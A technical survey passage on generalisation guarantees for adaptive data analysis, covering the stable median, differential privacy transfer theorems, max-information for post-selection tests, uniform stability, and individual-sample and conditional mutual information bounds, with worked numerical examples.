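Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median*, had already achieved a high-probability guarantee that scales with the standard deviation, using a more complicated algorithm. The algorithm divides the sample into groups of $b$ records, computes the answer to each query separately on every group, and returns an approximate median of the group answers.

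The median has to be private, so the algorithm rounds the group answers to a finite grid and gives each grid value $x$ a score $c(x)$, the number of group answers below $x$ or the number above $x$, whichever is larger. It returns $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon c(x)/2}$. Values near the median have the lowest scores, so they are the most likely to be returned. Replacing an entire group changes each score by at most 1, so the algorithm is $\varepsilon$-differentially private even when all $b$ records in a group change together.

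This protection of whole groups is what makes the method accurate. For any value $x$, the share of groups whose answer is at most $x$ is itself the sample mean of a statistical query, with groups in place of records. Privacy therefore keeps this share close to the probability that a fresh group would give an answer of at most $x$. A value near the middle of the group answers must then lie between the lower and upper quartiles for fresh groups. By Chebyshev's inequality, everything between the quartiles is within two standard deviations of the mean, and the mean of $b$ records has standard deviation $\mathrm{sd}(\psi)/\sqrt b$. With probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer thus has an error of at most

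$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{sd}(\psi_j)}{\sqrt b}+\zeta,$$

where $\zeta$ is the spacing of the grid. The number of records needed is of order $b\sqrt{k\ln(1/\beta)}\,\ln(k/(\beta\zeta))$.

A tiny failure probability therefore makes little difference, and neither does a fine grid. The range of the query also matters only through a logarithm, whereas the floor in the calibrated algorithm grows in proportion to the range. The method extends to any statistic computable on $b$ records, including one with infinite variance, because such a statistic still has quartiles.

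One drawback is that each group contains only a small part of the data. If the analyst wants the lowest loss that any model in some family can achieve, the estimate from a small sample is biased downwards, because the best-looking model has partly fitted noise. This bias can be about $k^{1/4}$ times as large as on the full sample, or 5.6 times for a thousand queries. Bassily and colleagues' low-sensitivity method uses the full sample for every answer, but adds noise in proportion to the range of the loss. Which method is better depends on how rich the family is and how much the minimum varies from sample to sample.

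The constants are also large. For a grid of 100 values and a total failure probability of 5 per cent over 1,000 queries, the paper's condition for an accurate median requires about $230/\varepsilon$ groups. With 10,000 records, even single-record groups would mean $\varepsilon=0.023$ per answer. Over 1,000 answers the total $\varepsilon$ is about 2.5, far too large to keep the sample shares close to the true probabilities. At this size the simple version of the method has no guarantee, while the calibrated algorithm has a modest one.

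### Typical stability

*Typical Stability* (Bassily and Freund, 2016) analysed noise scaled to the standard deviation before either of these papers. Its stability condition ignores a small set of unlikely samples and requires the output distributions on the rest to be close, in much the same sense as differential privacy. Feldman and Steinke note that the resulting error scales correctly with the standard deviation, but that its dependence on the number of queries is no better than for naive methods.

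The reason is that typical stability compares whole samples, while ALKL stability compares samples that differ by one record. The means of two typical samples differ by about $\mathrm{sd}(\psi)/\sqrt n$, whereas removing a typical record changes the mean by only about $\mathrm{sd}(\psi)/n$. To hide the larger difference over $k$ answers, the noise needs a standard deviation of about $\mathrm{sd}(\psi)\sqrt{k/n}$. With 10,000 records and 1,000 queries, that is $0.32\,\mathrm{sd}(\psi)$, the same as the sampling error from ten fresh records. The calibrated algorithm's noise is $0.028\,\mathrm{sd}(\psi)$ for any query above the floor.

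In return, comparing whole samples does not require independent records. Bassily and Freund allow any dependence between records, provided the analyst asks only concentrated queries, whose sample means would be close to their true means if the queries were chosen in advance. Kontorovich and colleagues, in *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* (2022), point out that this method requires knowing the level of concentration beforehand. Their own algorithm does not require this, and it allows the level to differ between queries.

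*Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) shows that the weak dependence on $k$ is unavoidable for correlated data if the mechanism adds noise from one fixed distribution. Such a mechanism can answer only about $n$ concentrated queries on correlated data, compared with about $n^2$ on independent records, even when the queries are equally concentrated in both cases.

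In their counterexample, a single secret index determines the whole sample. The possible records fall into $1/c$ groups, where $c$ is the deviation that a concentrated query may have. The index selects one record from each group, and the sample contains $cn$ copies of each selected record. Each of the analyst's queries assigns random values of 0 and 1 to the records in one group and 0 to all others. The sample mean is then either 0 or $c$, so the query is concentrated, but the noisy answer still reveals a little about the index. The analyst keeps a score for every possible index and raises it when the answers agree with that index. After about $\frac1{c^2}\ln\frac1{c\gamma}$ queries, where $\gamma$ is the permitted probability of a larger deviation, the true index has the highest score. A last query, equal to 1 on the records with that index and 0 elsewhere, has a sample mean of 1 and a true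 mean close to 0. For independent records $\gamma$ would be about $2e^{-2nc^2}$, and substituting this value gives a number of queries of order $n$.

Rapoport and colleagues also give a shorter proof that adding noise achieves this rate. They compare the real mechanism with a hypothetical one that adds the same noise to the true means and so reveals nothing about the sample. As long as every sample mean stays within $c$ of its true mean, the two mechanisms are hard to tell apart for about $1/c^2$ queries, up to logarithmic factors.

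### High probability with ordinary noise

For independent records, Shenfeld and Ligett obtained a high-probability guarantee that depends on the variance and needs no special algorithm. Their paper, *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity* (conference version 2023), analyses plain normal noise of a fixed size. In 2019 they had proposed local statistical stability, a condition that is necessary and sufficient for adaptive generalisation under certain assumptions, but it composes so poorly that it led to no new algorithms.

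Suppose every query has values between 0 and 1 and a variance of at most $\sigma^2$. They show that, with high probability, all $k$ errors are at most $\alpha$ if the number of records is at least of order

$$\sqrt k\,\max\Big\{\frac1\alpha,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}\Big\},$$

times a logarithmic factor. The usual analysis through differential privacy has $1/\alpha^2$ in place of the maximum. The result also covers unbounded subgaussian queries, for which differential privacy gives no guarantee.

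The proof starts from the covariance between a query and the Bayes factor, the factor by which the earlier answers make a record more or less likely. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The query contributes $\sigma$. The spread of the Bayes factor depends on how much the earlier answers would change if one record $x$ replaced another record $y$, which is governed by

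$$\frac{1}{n\eta}\sqrt{\sum_{j}\big(\psi_j(x)-\psi_j(y)\big)^2},$$

where $\eta$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Differential privacy takes the worst pair $x,y$, for which the square root can be as large as $\sqrt k$. For two records drawn from the population it is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{2k}$. The product is therefore of order $\sigma^2\sqrt k/(n\eta)$, and $\sigma$ appears twice, once from the new query and once from the old ones. To make the argument work for adaptive queries, Shenfeld and Ligett define a stability condition, pairwise concentration, that keeps track of each pair of data sets and of the queries the analyst actually asked.

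The 2021 version states explicit constants for Laplace noise. With 1,000 queries, an error of 0.05 and a failure probability of 5 per cent, about 176,000 records are enough if the standard deviation is at most 0.1. Data splitting would need about 226,000 by Bernstein's inequality, a tail bound that accounts for the variance. For balanced queries, the noise guarantee requires 5.2 million records, while data splitting requires 2.1 million. Noise compares better as the number of queries $k$ grows, because its requirement increases roughly as $\sqrt k$, while the requirement for data splitting increases roughly as $k$.

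This guarantee requires a limit on the variance before the session starts, and if that limit covers every query, one balanced query raises it for all of them. Feldman and Steinke's calibrated algorithm instead measures the variance of each query as it arrives, so the guarantee can't directly replace it. Shenfeld and Ligett also report that Blanc proved a variance-dependent guarantee in 2023 for a different mechanism, which applies randomised rounding and then subsampling.

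Gribelyuk and colleagues' new mechanism has made the variance of the queries less important, because the guarantee is the same for any variance. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the mechanism needs about 13,000 records for 1,000 queries and $\alpha=0.01$. Shenfeld and Ligett's rate gives about 79,000 records for balanced queries, but about 3,200 for queries with a standard deviation of 0.1. Ordinary noise may therefore still be better when the analyst knows in advance that every query has a small variance.

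## From an average guarantee to a confident one

An analyst usually has one sample and wants to know how likely it is to be misleading. A bound on the expected gap is not enough to determine this, because the average can be small even when some samples have large gaps, if those gaps are rare or cancel each other out.

Markov's inequality gives a tail bound from the expected absolute gap. Feldman and Steinke point out that it cannot be applied to the signed gap, which can be negative. With 10,000 records, a 0-or-1 loss and 1 nat of information, the expected absolute gap is at most 0.0092, so a gap above 0.05 has probability at most about 18 per cent. This bound is poor because Markov's inequality does not use the fact that averages of independent records are rarely far from their mean.

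### How much more likely a bad event becomes

Let $S'$ be a fresh sample, independent of the output $W$, and let $E$ be any bad event that involves a sample and an output, such as a gap larger than $\alpha$. Feldman and Steinke prove that if $(S',W)$ falls in $E$ with probability at most $\delta$, then

$$\Pr\big((S,W)\in E\big)\le\frac{I(S;W)+\ln2}{\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

For the proof, let $p$ be the probability of $E$ on the reused sample and $q$ its probability on the fresh one. Reporting only whether $E$ happened is a form of post-processing, so the divergence between a coin with heads probability $p$ and one with heads probability $q$ is at most $I(S;W)$. Written out, this is

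$$p\ln\frac1q+(1-p)\ln\frac1{1-q}-H(p)\le I(S;W),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the first coin. The middle term is never negative and $H(p)$ is at most $\ln 2$. Rearranging gives the lemma.

For a 0-or-1 loss and a fresh sample of 10,000 records, a gap above 0.05 in either direction has probability at most $2e^{-2n\alpha^2}=2e^{-50}$. If the output carries 1 nat, the probability on the reused sample is at most

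$$\frac{1+0.693}{50-0.693}\approx0.034.$$

Solving the inequality for $p$ numerically, without rounding the entropy up to $\ln2$, lowers this to 2.2 per cent. *Learners that Use Little Information* contains the same lemma in bits, but its final formula drops a factor of $\log_2e\approx1.44$ and gives 5.0 per cent.

Xu and Raginsky state their tail bound as a sample size. If the loss is $\sigma$-subgaussian for every output, the gap is at most $\alpha$ in absolute value, except with probability $\beta$, when

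$$n\ge\frac{8\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}\Big(\frac{I(S;W)}{\beta}+\ln\frac2\beta\Big).$$

In the same example this gives a failure probability of about 10 per cent, and lowering it to 3.4 per cent would take about 26,500 records. Xu and Raginsky's formula is better when the information is tiny and $\beta$ is small, because the $\ln2$ in Feldman and Steinke's lemma remains even if $I(S;W)$ is zero. If $I(S;W)\le\beta\ln(2/\beta)$, their formula requires only $16\sigma^2\ln(2/\beta)/\alpha^2$ records, eight times as many as for an output independent of the sample.

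### Why the failure probability falls so slowly

In both bounds, making the failure probability $\beta$ ten times smaller takes roughly ten times as many records, unless the information is tiny. For independent data, the number of records needed grows only with $\ln(1/\beta)$. The example of an algorithm that rarely uses its data shows that a better proof could not remove this difference.

In the coin-flipping example with 10,000 records and a list of $e^{55}$ classifiers (about $8\times10^{23}$), every classifier has a population error of 0.5, but the best one on the sample almost always has a sample error below 0.45. An algorithm could return this best classifier with probability $\beta$, and otherwise return one fixed classifier without looking at the sample. The choice between the two is independent of the data, so the output carries at most $55\beta$ nats of information about the sample.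 With $\beta=1/55$, this is at most 1 nat, and the gap between sample and population error exceeds 0.05 with probability 1.8 per cent. No bound based on mutual information alone can therefore go below 1.8 per cent here, and the numerical solution above already gave 2.2 per cent.

The algorithm need not be random. *Learners that Use Little Information* constructs a deterministic one for data in which every label is 1. The construction fixes roughly $2^n/n$ sets, each containing at most half of the possible points, such that a sample of $n$ points falls entirely inside one of them with probability between $1/n$ and $4/n$. If the sample does, the algorithm returns the rule that predicts 1 inside that set and 0 outside, which fits the sample perfectly and errs on at least half the population. Otherwise it always predicts 1. Identifying one of the sets takes about $n$ bits, but the algorithm returns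 such a rule only with probability of order $1/n$, so the information stays below a constant for every $n$.

Mutual information averages over samples, so it can be small even when an algorithm reveals a great deal in rare cases. Max-KL stability allows much less of this, because it limits the probability of every event on every sample.

### The transfer theorem

A transfer theorem turns accuracy on the sample into accuracy on the population. Bassily and colleagues prove one for mechanisms that answer $k$ adaptive queries. For statistical queries it makes two assumptions:

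- The whole interaction is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-max-KL stable with $\varepsilon=\alpha/64$ and $\delta=\alpha\beta/32$.
- Every answer is within $\alpha/8$ of the sample mean, except with probability $\alpha\beta/16$.

Then all $k$ answers are within $\alpha$ of the population means with probability at least $1-\beta$.

The proof extends the monitor from the analysis of fixed noise. That monitor examined one session and picked its worst query, which controlled the average error. The new one examines many sessions at once, so that even a rare failure is likely to appear somewhere. It runs by contradiction:

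1. Suppose some answer is wrong by more than $\alpha$ with probability above $\beta$. Draw $T=\lfloor1/\beta\rfloor$ independent samples and run a separate session on each, with the same mechanism and the same analyst.
2. The monitor finds the answer with the largest error among all $kT$ and outputs its query, flipped if necessary as before, together with the number of the session it came from.
3. At least one session fails with probability above $1-(1-\beta)^T\ge1/2$, so the selected answer has an expected error above $\alpha/2$.
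4. The answers are close to their own sample means in all $T$ sessions, except with probability $T\alpha\beta/16\le\alpha/16$. Allowing for this, the selected query's sample mean must differ from its population mean by at least $\alpha/4$ on average.
5. Stability limits this same difference to $\alpha/8$, which is a contradiction.

The last step is where differential privacy does better than the weaker conditions. Replacing one record changes only one session, so the monitor has the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as the mechanism. The swapping argument then has to cover every session the monitor might select. It compares averages of the form

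$$\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb{E}\big(\mathbf 1\{\text{session }t\text{ selected}\}\,\psi(Z_{t,i})\big)$$

before and after record $i$ of each session is replaced. Stability multiplies each term by at most $e^\varepsilon$ and adds at most $\delta$. The monitor selects only one session, so the terms sum to at most 1 and the multiplicative changes cost $e^\varepsilon-1$ in total, however many sessions there are. The additive changes cost $T\delta$. For statistical queries the selected gap is therefore at most $e^\varepsilon-1+T\delta$ on average.

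Under total-variation stability the whole change is additive, so the bound grows in proportion to $T$. Mutual information grows in the same way. Xu and Raginsky use the same monitor, and their $T$ sessions carry up to $T\,I(S;W)$ nats plus $\ln(2T)$ for the monitor's choice. Since $T$ is about $1/\beta$, this gives the term $I/\beta$ in their sample size. Privacy still requires $\delta$ to shrink with $\beta$, but the standard deviation of normal noise only has to grow roughly as $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$.

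Bassily and colleagues also prove a version that does not involve answers at all. If an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-max-KL stable algorithm outputs a statistical query, with $\varepsilon<1/3$, $\delta<\varepsilon/4$ and $n\ge\ln(4\varepsilon/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, then

$$\Pr\big(|L_S(\psi)-L_\mu(\psi)|\ge18\varepsilon\big)<\frac\delta\varepsilon.$$

Here the monitor has to look at the samples to find the query that overfits most. To stay stable, it selects a query at random, with a probability that increases exponentially with the query's gap. This adds another $\varepsilon$ to the stability parameter.

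Their optimality claim concerns the failure probability $\delta/\varepsilon$. Let the records be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and split the sample into $1/\varepsilon$ blocks of $\varepsilon n$ records. An algorithm publishes each block in full with probability $\delta$ and outputs the query that equals 1 on the published records and 0 elsewhere. Replacing one record affects only one block, so the algorithm is $(0,\delta)$-max-KL stable. The query's population mean is zero, but its sample mean is at least $\varepsilon$ if any block is published. The probability that at least one block is published is at least $\delta/(2\varepsilon)$, which is half the theorem's limit.

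With 10,000 records and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the condition on $n$ requires $\varepsilon$ to be at least 0.0245. The theorem's bound on the gap is $18\varepsilon$, so the smallest upper bound it can give is 0.44.

### A shorter proof by redrawing the sample

Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019) avoid the monitor and obtain much better constants in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*. Their proof uses the posterior distribution of the sample given the transcript, which also appears in the definition of Bayes stability.

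Suppose that, after the session ends, the sample is replaced with a new one drawn from its posterior given the transcript. This leaves the joint distribution of sample and transcript unchanged, so any guarantee that the answers are close to the sample means also holds for the new sample. The answers were fixed before the redraw, so if one were more than $\alpha_0+c$ from the query's posterior mean, the new sample's mean would be more than $\alpha_0$ from that answer with probability at least $c$. Therefore, if the mechanism is accurate to within $\alpha_0$ on the sample except with probability $\beta_0$, all its answers are within $\alpha_0+c$ of the posterior means except with probability $\beta_0/c$. This part of the argument does not use privacy.

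Privacy then keeps the posterior means close to the population means. For pure $\varepsilon$-differential privacy, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{\Pr(Z_i=z\mid\text{transcript})}{\Pr(Z_i=z)}=\frac{\Pr(\text{transcript}\mid Z_i=z)}{\Pr(\text{transcript})}\le e^\varepsilon,$$

so the posterior mean of a function between 0 and 1 exceeds its population mean by at most $e^\varepsilon-1$. Applying this to one minus the function covers the other direction. When $\delta$ is positive, the limit becomes $e^\varepsilon-1+2d$, except with probability $\delta/d$. Adding the two parts gives, for any positive $c$ and $d$,

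$$\Pr\Big(\max_{j\le k}|a_j-L_\mu(\psi_j)|>\alpha_0+e^\varepsilon-1+c+2d\Big)\le\frac{\beta_0}{c}+\frac{\delta}{d}.$$

The divisions by $c$ and $d$ resemble Markov's inequality, but they add little error when the noise is normal. Making $\beta_0$ and $\delta$ a thousand times smaller increases the error only through the square root of a logarithm.

For 1,000 queries, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5 per cent, Jung and colleagues' formula requires about 270,000 records. Bassily and colleagues' theorem requires more than 7 million with its printed constants, which they did not try to optimise. Jung and colleagues also compare their bound with a numerically optimised version of the older one, and theirs still begins to outperform data splitting at far smaller sample sizes.

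### Max-information and hypothesis tests

The transfer theorem covers averages and other queries that change little when one record changes. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It can change a lot when one record changes, so the theorem does not cover it. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) handles tests chosen after looking at the data by using max-information, a measure Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015.

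An algorithm has $\nu$-approximate max-information of at most $m$ nats if, for every event $E$,

$$\Pr\big((S,W)\in E\big)\le e^{m}\,\Pr\big((S',W)\in E\big)+\nu.$$

If an analysis has $\nu$-approximate max-information of at most $m$ nats, the analyst can keep the probability of a false discovery to at most 5 per cent by rejecting the null hypothesis only when the p-value is at most $(0.05-\nu)e^{-m}$. Rogers and colleagues measure $m$ in bits, so they use $2^m$ in place of $e^m$. With 1 nat of max-information and $\nu=0$, the threshold is 0.018. With 1 nat of mutual information, Feldman and Steinke's lemma gives a threshold of $2\times10^{-15}$.

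Pure $\varepsilon$-differential privacy limits max-information to $\varepsilon n$ nats for any distribution of the sample. For independent records there is a much better limit,

$$m\le\frac{\varepsilon^2n}{2}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac n2\ln\frac2\nu}.$$

With 10,000 records, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\nu=0.001$, this limit is 2.45 nats, so an analyst who selects a test in this way should reject the null hypothesis only if the p-value is below 0.0042. The general limit would be 100 nats.

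For the same algorithm, mutual information gives a much weaker tail bound than max-information. The algorithm's mutual information is at most 0.5 nats, so by Feldman and Steinke's lemma the probability of a gap above 0.05 is at most 2.4 per cent. The max-information bound, with a very small $\nu$, puts the same probability below $10^{-18}$.

Rogers and colleagues extend the result to $\delta>0$, with max-information of order $n\varepsilon^2+n\sqrt{\delta/\varepsilon}$ and $\nu$ of order $n\sqrt{\delta/\varepsilon}$. Keeping $\nu$ small requires a very small $\delta$. In the example, ignoring constants, keeping $\nu$ at 0.001 requires $\delta=10^{-16}$.

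This extension also holds only for independent records, which limits the order in which analyses can be run. An approximately private algorithm can be followed by algorithms with bounded max-information for every distribution, but the guarantee fails in the reverse order. Rogers and colleagues construct an algorithm with few possible outputs and an approximately private one that, run in that order, together reveal the entire sample. The first output makes the records dependent, so the bound for the second algorithm no longer applies. Pure differential privacy has no such restriction.

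### Confidence from stability of the loss

Uniform stability, which limits only the change in the loss and allows deterministic algorithms, also gives good tail bounds for a single analysis.

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and removing one record changes it by at most $u$ at any point. Bousquet and Elisseeff showed in 2002 that, with probability at least $1-\beta$, the gap is at most

$$2u+(4nu+1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}}.$$

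With 10,000 records and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the bound on the generalisation gap is 0.076 if the uniform stability parameter $u$ is $1/n$. If $u=1/\sqrt n$, a common rate for regularised methods, the bound is 6.1, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1, even though the expected gap is at most 0.02.

Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, used an amplified monitor to reduce the main term from order $u\sqrt{n\ln(1/\beta)}$ to order $\sqrt{u\ln(1/\beta)}$. They improved this further the following year. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, then gave a shorter proof of a slightly stronger bound, of order

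$$u\ln n\,\ln\frac1\beta+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{n}}.$$

Apart from the logarithms, this is as good as the bound on the expected gap plus the ordinary sampling error. The logarithms matter at moderate sample sizes. With all constants set to 1, the example with $u=1/\sqrt n$ gives 0.21 for the 2018 rate and 0.45 for the 2020 rate, and the newer bound is tighter only for larger samples.

All these bounds cover only the loss for which the analyst proved stability, so they give no protection for later questions.

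### Which guarantee to ask for

A bound on the expected gap is enough for comparing algorithms, or for a procedure run on many samples where only the average result matters, but not for a decision that rests on one sample.

If only one final model needs assessing, the simplest solution is to set some records aside and use them once. With 2,000 fresh records, the measured error rate is within 0.036 of the true one with probability 99 per cent, whatever the training algorithm. If no records can be spared, a high-probability bound from uniform stability is a natural choice for a deterministic method with small $u$. An analyst who will test hypotheses suggested by the data needs a bound on max-information, preferably one obtained from pure differential privacy if several analyses will be run in sequence.

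For adaptive queries, the choice depends on how rare failures must be. The table shows approximately how many records are needed to keep all 1,000 answers within 0.1 of the truth. The mutual-information and privacy figures are for normally distributed noise of the best fixed size. The mutual-information figures come from using ALKL stability to limit the information in the transcript and applying Feldman and Steinke's lemma, where the bad event is that at least one of the 1,000 queries has a large gap.

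| Allowed failure probability | Mutual-information lemma | Privacy, Jung and colleagues | Data splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70,000 | 270,000 | 530,000 |
| 0.1% | 630,000 | 390,000 | 730,000 |
| One in a million | 70 million | 580,000 | 1.1 million |

At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the theoretically weaker tool needs only about a quarter as many records because its constants are much better. When the failure probability must be below a few in a thousand, an analyst should ask for differential privacy with an explicit $\delta$ and check that $\delta$ is well below the allowed failure probability.

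## Repairing a bound that is infinite or too large

The right way to repair a bound based on $I(S;W)$ depends on why it fails. Some well-behaved statistical algorithms have infinite mutual information with their sample, which makes the bound useless. In other cases the information is finite, but the bound is many times larger than the true generalisation gap.

The sample mean shows most of the faults at once. Let the records be normal with variance 1, let $W$ be the average of $n$ of them, and let the loss be $(w-z)^2$. For a fresh record, $W-Z'$ has variance $1+1/n$. For a record in the sample, $W-Z_i$ has variance $1-1/n$, because the record pulls the average towards itself. Hence

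$$\mathrm{gen}=\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)-\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)=\frac2n,$$

which is 0.02 for $n=100$.

### Finding the fault

For the sample mean, $I(S;W)$ is infinite because the joint distribution of $S$ and $W$ puts all its probability on cases where $w$ is exactly the mean of $s$. These cases would have probability zero if $S$ and $W$ were independent. $I(S;W)$ is also infinite for almost any other deterministic algorithm whose output varies continuously.

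A quick test is to imagine rounding the output to different precisions. The mean of 100 records carries about 3.7 nats of information about the sample when rounded to two decimal places, and about 36 nats when rounded to sixteen. Each further digit adds another 2.3 nats, but the generalisation gap hardly changes. When the information keeps growing with the output's precision and the gap does not, most of the information is unrelated to overfitting.

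The sample mean also violates the standard bound's other assumption, that a single $\sigma$ makes the loss subgaussian for every $w$, because the variance of $(w-Z)^2$ grows without limit as $w$ moves away from the population mean. A repair therefore has to average over the outputs that the algorithm produces.

### One record at a time

Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, replaced $I(S;W)$ with the individual-sample mutual information $I(W;Z_i)$, the information that the output carries about one record alone. If the loss is $\sigma$-subgaussian, then

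$$|\mathrm{gen}|\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2\sigma^2I(W;Z_i)}.$$

The proof splits the expected gap into one term per record, as in the swapping argument, and applies the decoupling lemma to each term. It works if the subgaussian condition holds either for every fixed $w$ or for an independent pair $(W,Z')$.

For the sample mean, the other 99 records act as noise that hides the one in question. Given $Z_i$, the output is still normal with variance $(n-1)/n^2$, and

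$$I(W;Z_i)=\frac12\ln\frac{n}{n-1}\approx0.00503.$$

The loss on an independent record is 1.01 times a squared standard normal variable. Its upper tail is too heavy for the subgaussian condition, but an upper limit on the gap requires the condition only for the lower tail, where it holds with $\sigma^2=2\times1.01^2$. The bound is therefore 0.143, which is finite but seven times the true gap.

The new bound is never worse than the old one. For independent records, the chain rule implies that the individual terms $I(W;Z_i)$ add up to at most $I(S;W)$, and an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average.

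The improvement is largest when a few records carry most of the information. For the algorithm that releases one noisy record out of 1,000, stability limited the information to 12.5 nats and the gap to 0.079. With the same 12.5 nats, the individual-sample bound is $\tfrac1{1000}\sqrt{12.5/2}=0.0025$, because it takes the square root for each record before averaging. With the better limit of 1.63 nats, the bound is 0.0009.

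Bu and colleagues also give an example in which the bound is almost exact. Each record is a point in the plane with two independent standard normal coordinates. The output is a direction, and the loss is minus the record's component in that direction. All directions have the same population loss, so the best direction's apparent advantage on the sample is entirely overfitting. The true gap is $\sqrt{\pi/(2n)}$, or 0.125 for $n=100$. Here too $I(S;W)$ is infinite, but the mutual information between the output and each record is only about $\pi/(4n)$ nats, and the individual-sample bound is 0.126.

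Individual information is also easier to estimate, since it involves one record instead of $n$. Bu and colleagues trained a logistic regression with two features on each of 5,000 independent samples and used the results to estimate $I(W;Z_i)$. As the sample size grew, the estimated bound fell in much the same way as the generalisation gap. The method needs many fresh samples from the population, so an analyst with only one sample cannot use it.

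A small $I(W;Z_i)$ limits the expected gap but not the expected absolute gap. Suppose there are many equally likely kinds of record. An algorithm picks a random set that contains half of the kinds, including all those in the sample, then tosses a coin to return either this set or its complement. The loss is 1 inside the returned set and 0 outside. The sample risk is then always 0 or 1 while the population risk is 1/2, so the gap is always 0.5 or −0.5. Yet the output is independent of each single record, because each record is equally likely to fall inside or outside the returned set.

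### Adding a decoy for each record

Individual-sample information is still infinite when the output contains an exact copy of a record. For example, a natural algorithm for learning a threshold on the real line from $n=10{,}000$ records, labelled by an unknown cut-off, returns the smallest record with label 1. Its expected error is only about $1/n=0.0001$, but it could copy any of the records, so $I(W;Z_i)$ is infinite for every $i$.

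Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, solved this problem by changing what the output has to reveal. Their construction has three steps:

1. Draw $n$ pairs of records, all $2n$ independently from the population.
2. For each pair, toss a fair coin $B_i$ to decide which of the two records goes into the sample. The other is a "ghost" record.
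3. Run the algorithm on the $n$ selected records to obtain $W$.

Let $\tilde Z$ stand for all the pairs and $B$ for all the coins. The conditional mutual information (CMI) of the algorithm is

$$\mathrm{CMI}=I(W;B\mid\tilde Z).$$

Conditional mutual information (CMI) measures how well someone who knows both records in every pair could work out from $W$ which ones the algorithm received. The ghost records exist only in the proof, and the sample still consists of $n$ independent records from the population. The coin that selects a record from each pair has an entropy of $\ln2$, so CMI never exceeds $n\ln2$. An algorithm that reveals one record completely, and nothing about the others, has a CMI of $\ln2$, however many digits the record has.

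For a loss between 0 and 1, the basic bound is

$$|\mathrm{gen}|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{CMI}}{n}}.$$

In the proof, the average loss on the ghost records has expectation $\mathbb{E}L_\mu(W)$ because those records are fresh. The expected gap is therefore the expected difference in average loss between the ghosts and the sample. If the coins were independent of $W$, each pair's loss difference would lie between $-1$ and $1$ and have a random sign, so the average of the $n$ differences would have mean zero and be $1/\sqrt n$-subgaussian. The Donsker–Varadhan formula, with CMI as the divergence, then bounds how far the actual dependence between the coins and $W$ can move that mean from zero.

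CMI is never larger than $I(S;W)$, but the CMI bound is twice as large as the $I(S;W)$ bound for the same amount of information, because the difference between two losses can range over an interval of length 2. For example, when an algorithm picks the best of a thousand coin-flipping classifiers, both quantities are at most 6.9 nats because there are only a thousand possible outputs. At that value, the CMI bound is 0.037 and the $I(S;W)$ bound is 0.0186. The basic CMI bound becomes vacuous when CMI reaches $n/2$ nats, somewhat below its maximum of $n\ln2$.

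Steinke and Zakynthinou also prove a bound on the expected squared gap, which covers the case where positive and negative gaps cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}\big(L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)\big)^2\le\frac{3\,\mathrm{CMI}+2}{n}.$$

For algorithms with a small sample error, they give a bound without a square root, $\mathbb{E}L_\mu(W)\le2\,\mathbb{E}L_S(W)+3\,\mathrm{CMI}/n$. If the sample error is always zero, this improves to

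$$\mathbb{E}L_\mu(W)\le\frac{\mathrm{CMI}}{n\ln2}.$$

Hellström and colleagues point out that the constant cannot be smaller. Every algorithm has a CMI of at most $n\ln2$, so a smaller constant would guarantee that every algorithm learns something, which is false.

This last bound works well for the threshold algorithm. Of the candidates above the true cut-off, taken in order, the algorithm copies the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability about 1/4, and so on. The entropy of this choice is about $2\ln2$ nats, so the bound on the error is about $2/n=0.0002$, twice the true value.

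### Limiting CMI in practice

CMI depends on the population, but several familiar properties of an algorithm limit it for every population.

| Property of the algorithm | Limit on CMI |
|---|---|
| $k$ records from the sample determine the output | $k\ln(2n)$ |
| Minimises the sample error over a class of VC dimension $d$, with consistent tie-breaking | $d\ln n+2$ |
| $\varepsilon$-differential privacy with $\delta=0$ | $n\varepsilon^2/2$ |
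| $\varepsilon$-ALKL stability | $n\varepsilon$ |
| Total-variation stability with parameter $\eta$ | $n\eta$ |

The first row covers compression schemes. Once the $2n$ candidates are known, there are at most $(2n)^k$ ways to choose $k$ of them, so there are at most that many outputs. For the threshold algorithm, $k=1$, which gives 9.9 nats and an error bound of 0.0014. The direct calculation above was seven times better because it took into account that some choices are far more likely than others.

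The VC row also comes from counting, since the output can label the known candidates in only a limited number of ways. It does not hold for every algorithm that minimises the sample error, because an algorithm could use its choice among tied classifiers to encode the sample. Steinke and Zakynthinou rule this out by requiring the algorithm to return the same classifier if someone relabels the data, or adds more data, to agree perfectly with that classifier. For $d=10$ and 10,000 records, CMI is then at most 94 nats. This bounds the gap by 0.137 in general, and the population error by 0.0136 if the sample error is zero. Plain mutual information has no comparable limit, even for thresholds.

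For a stable algorithm, going through CMI makes the bound on the expected gap worse. Total-variation stability with $\eta=0.1$ limits the gap to 0.1 directly, but to 0.45 through CMI. The conversion to CMI is still useful because total-variation stability implies no limit on $I(S;W)$. It allows the bounds for squared gaps or small sample errors to be applied to algorithms with approximate differential privacy, where $\delta$ is positive.

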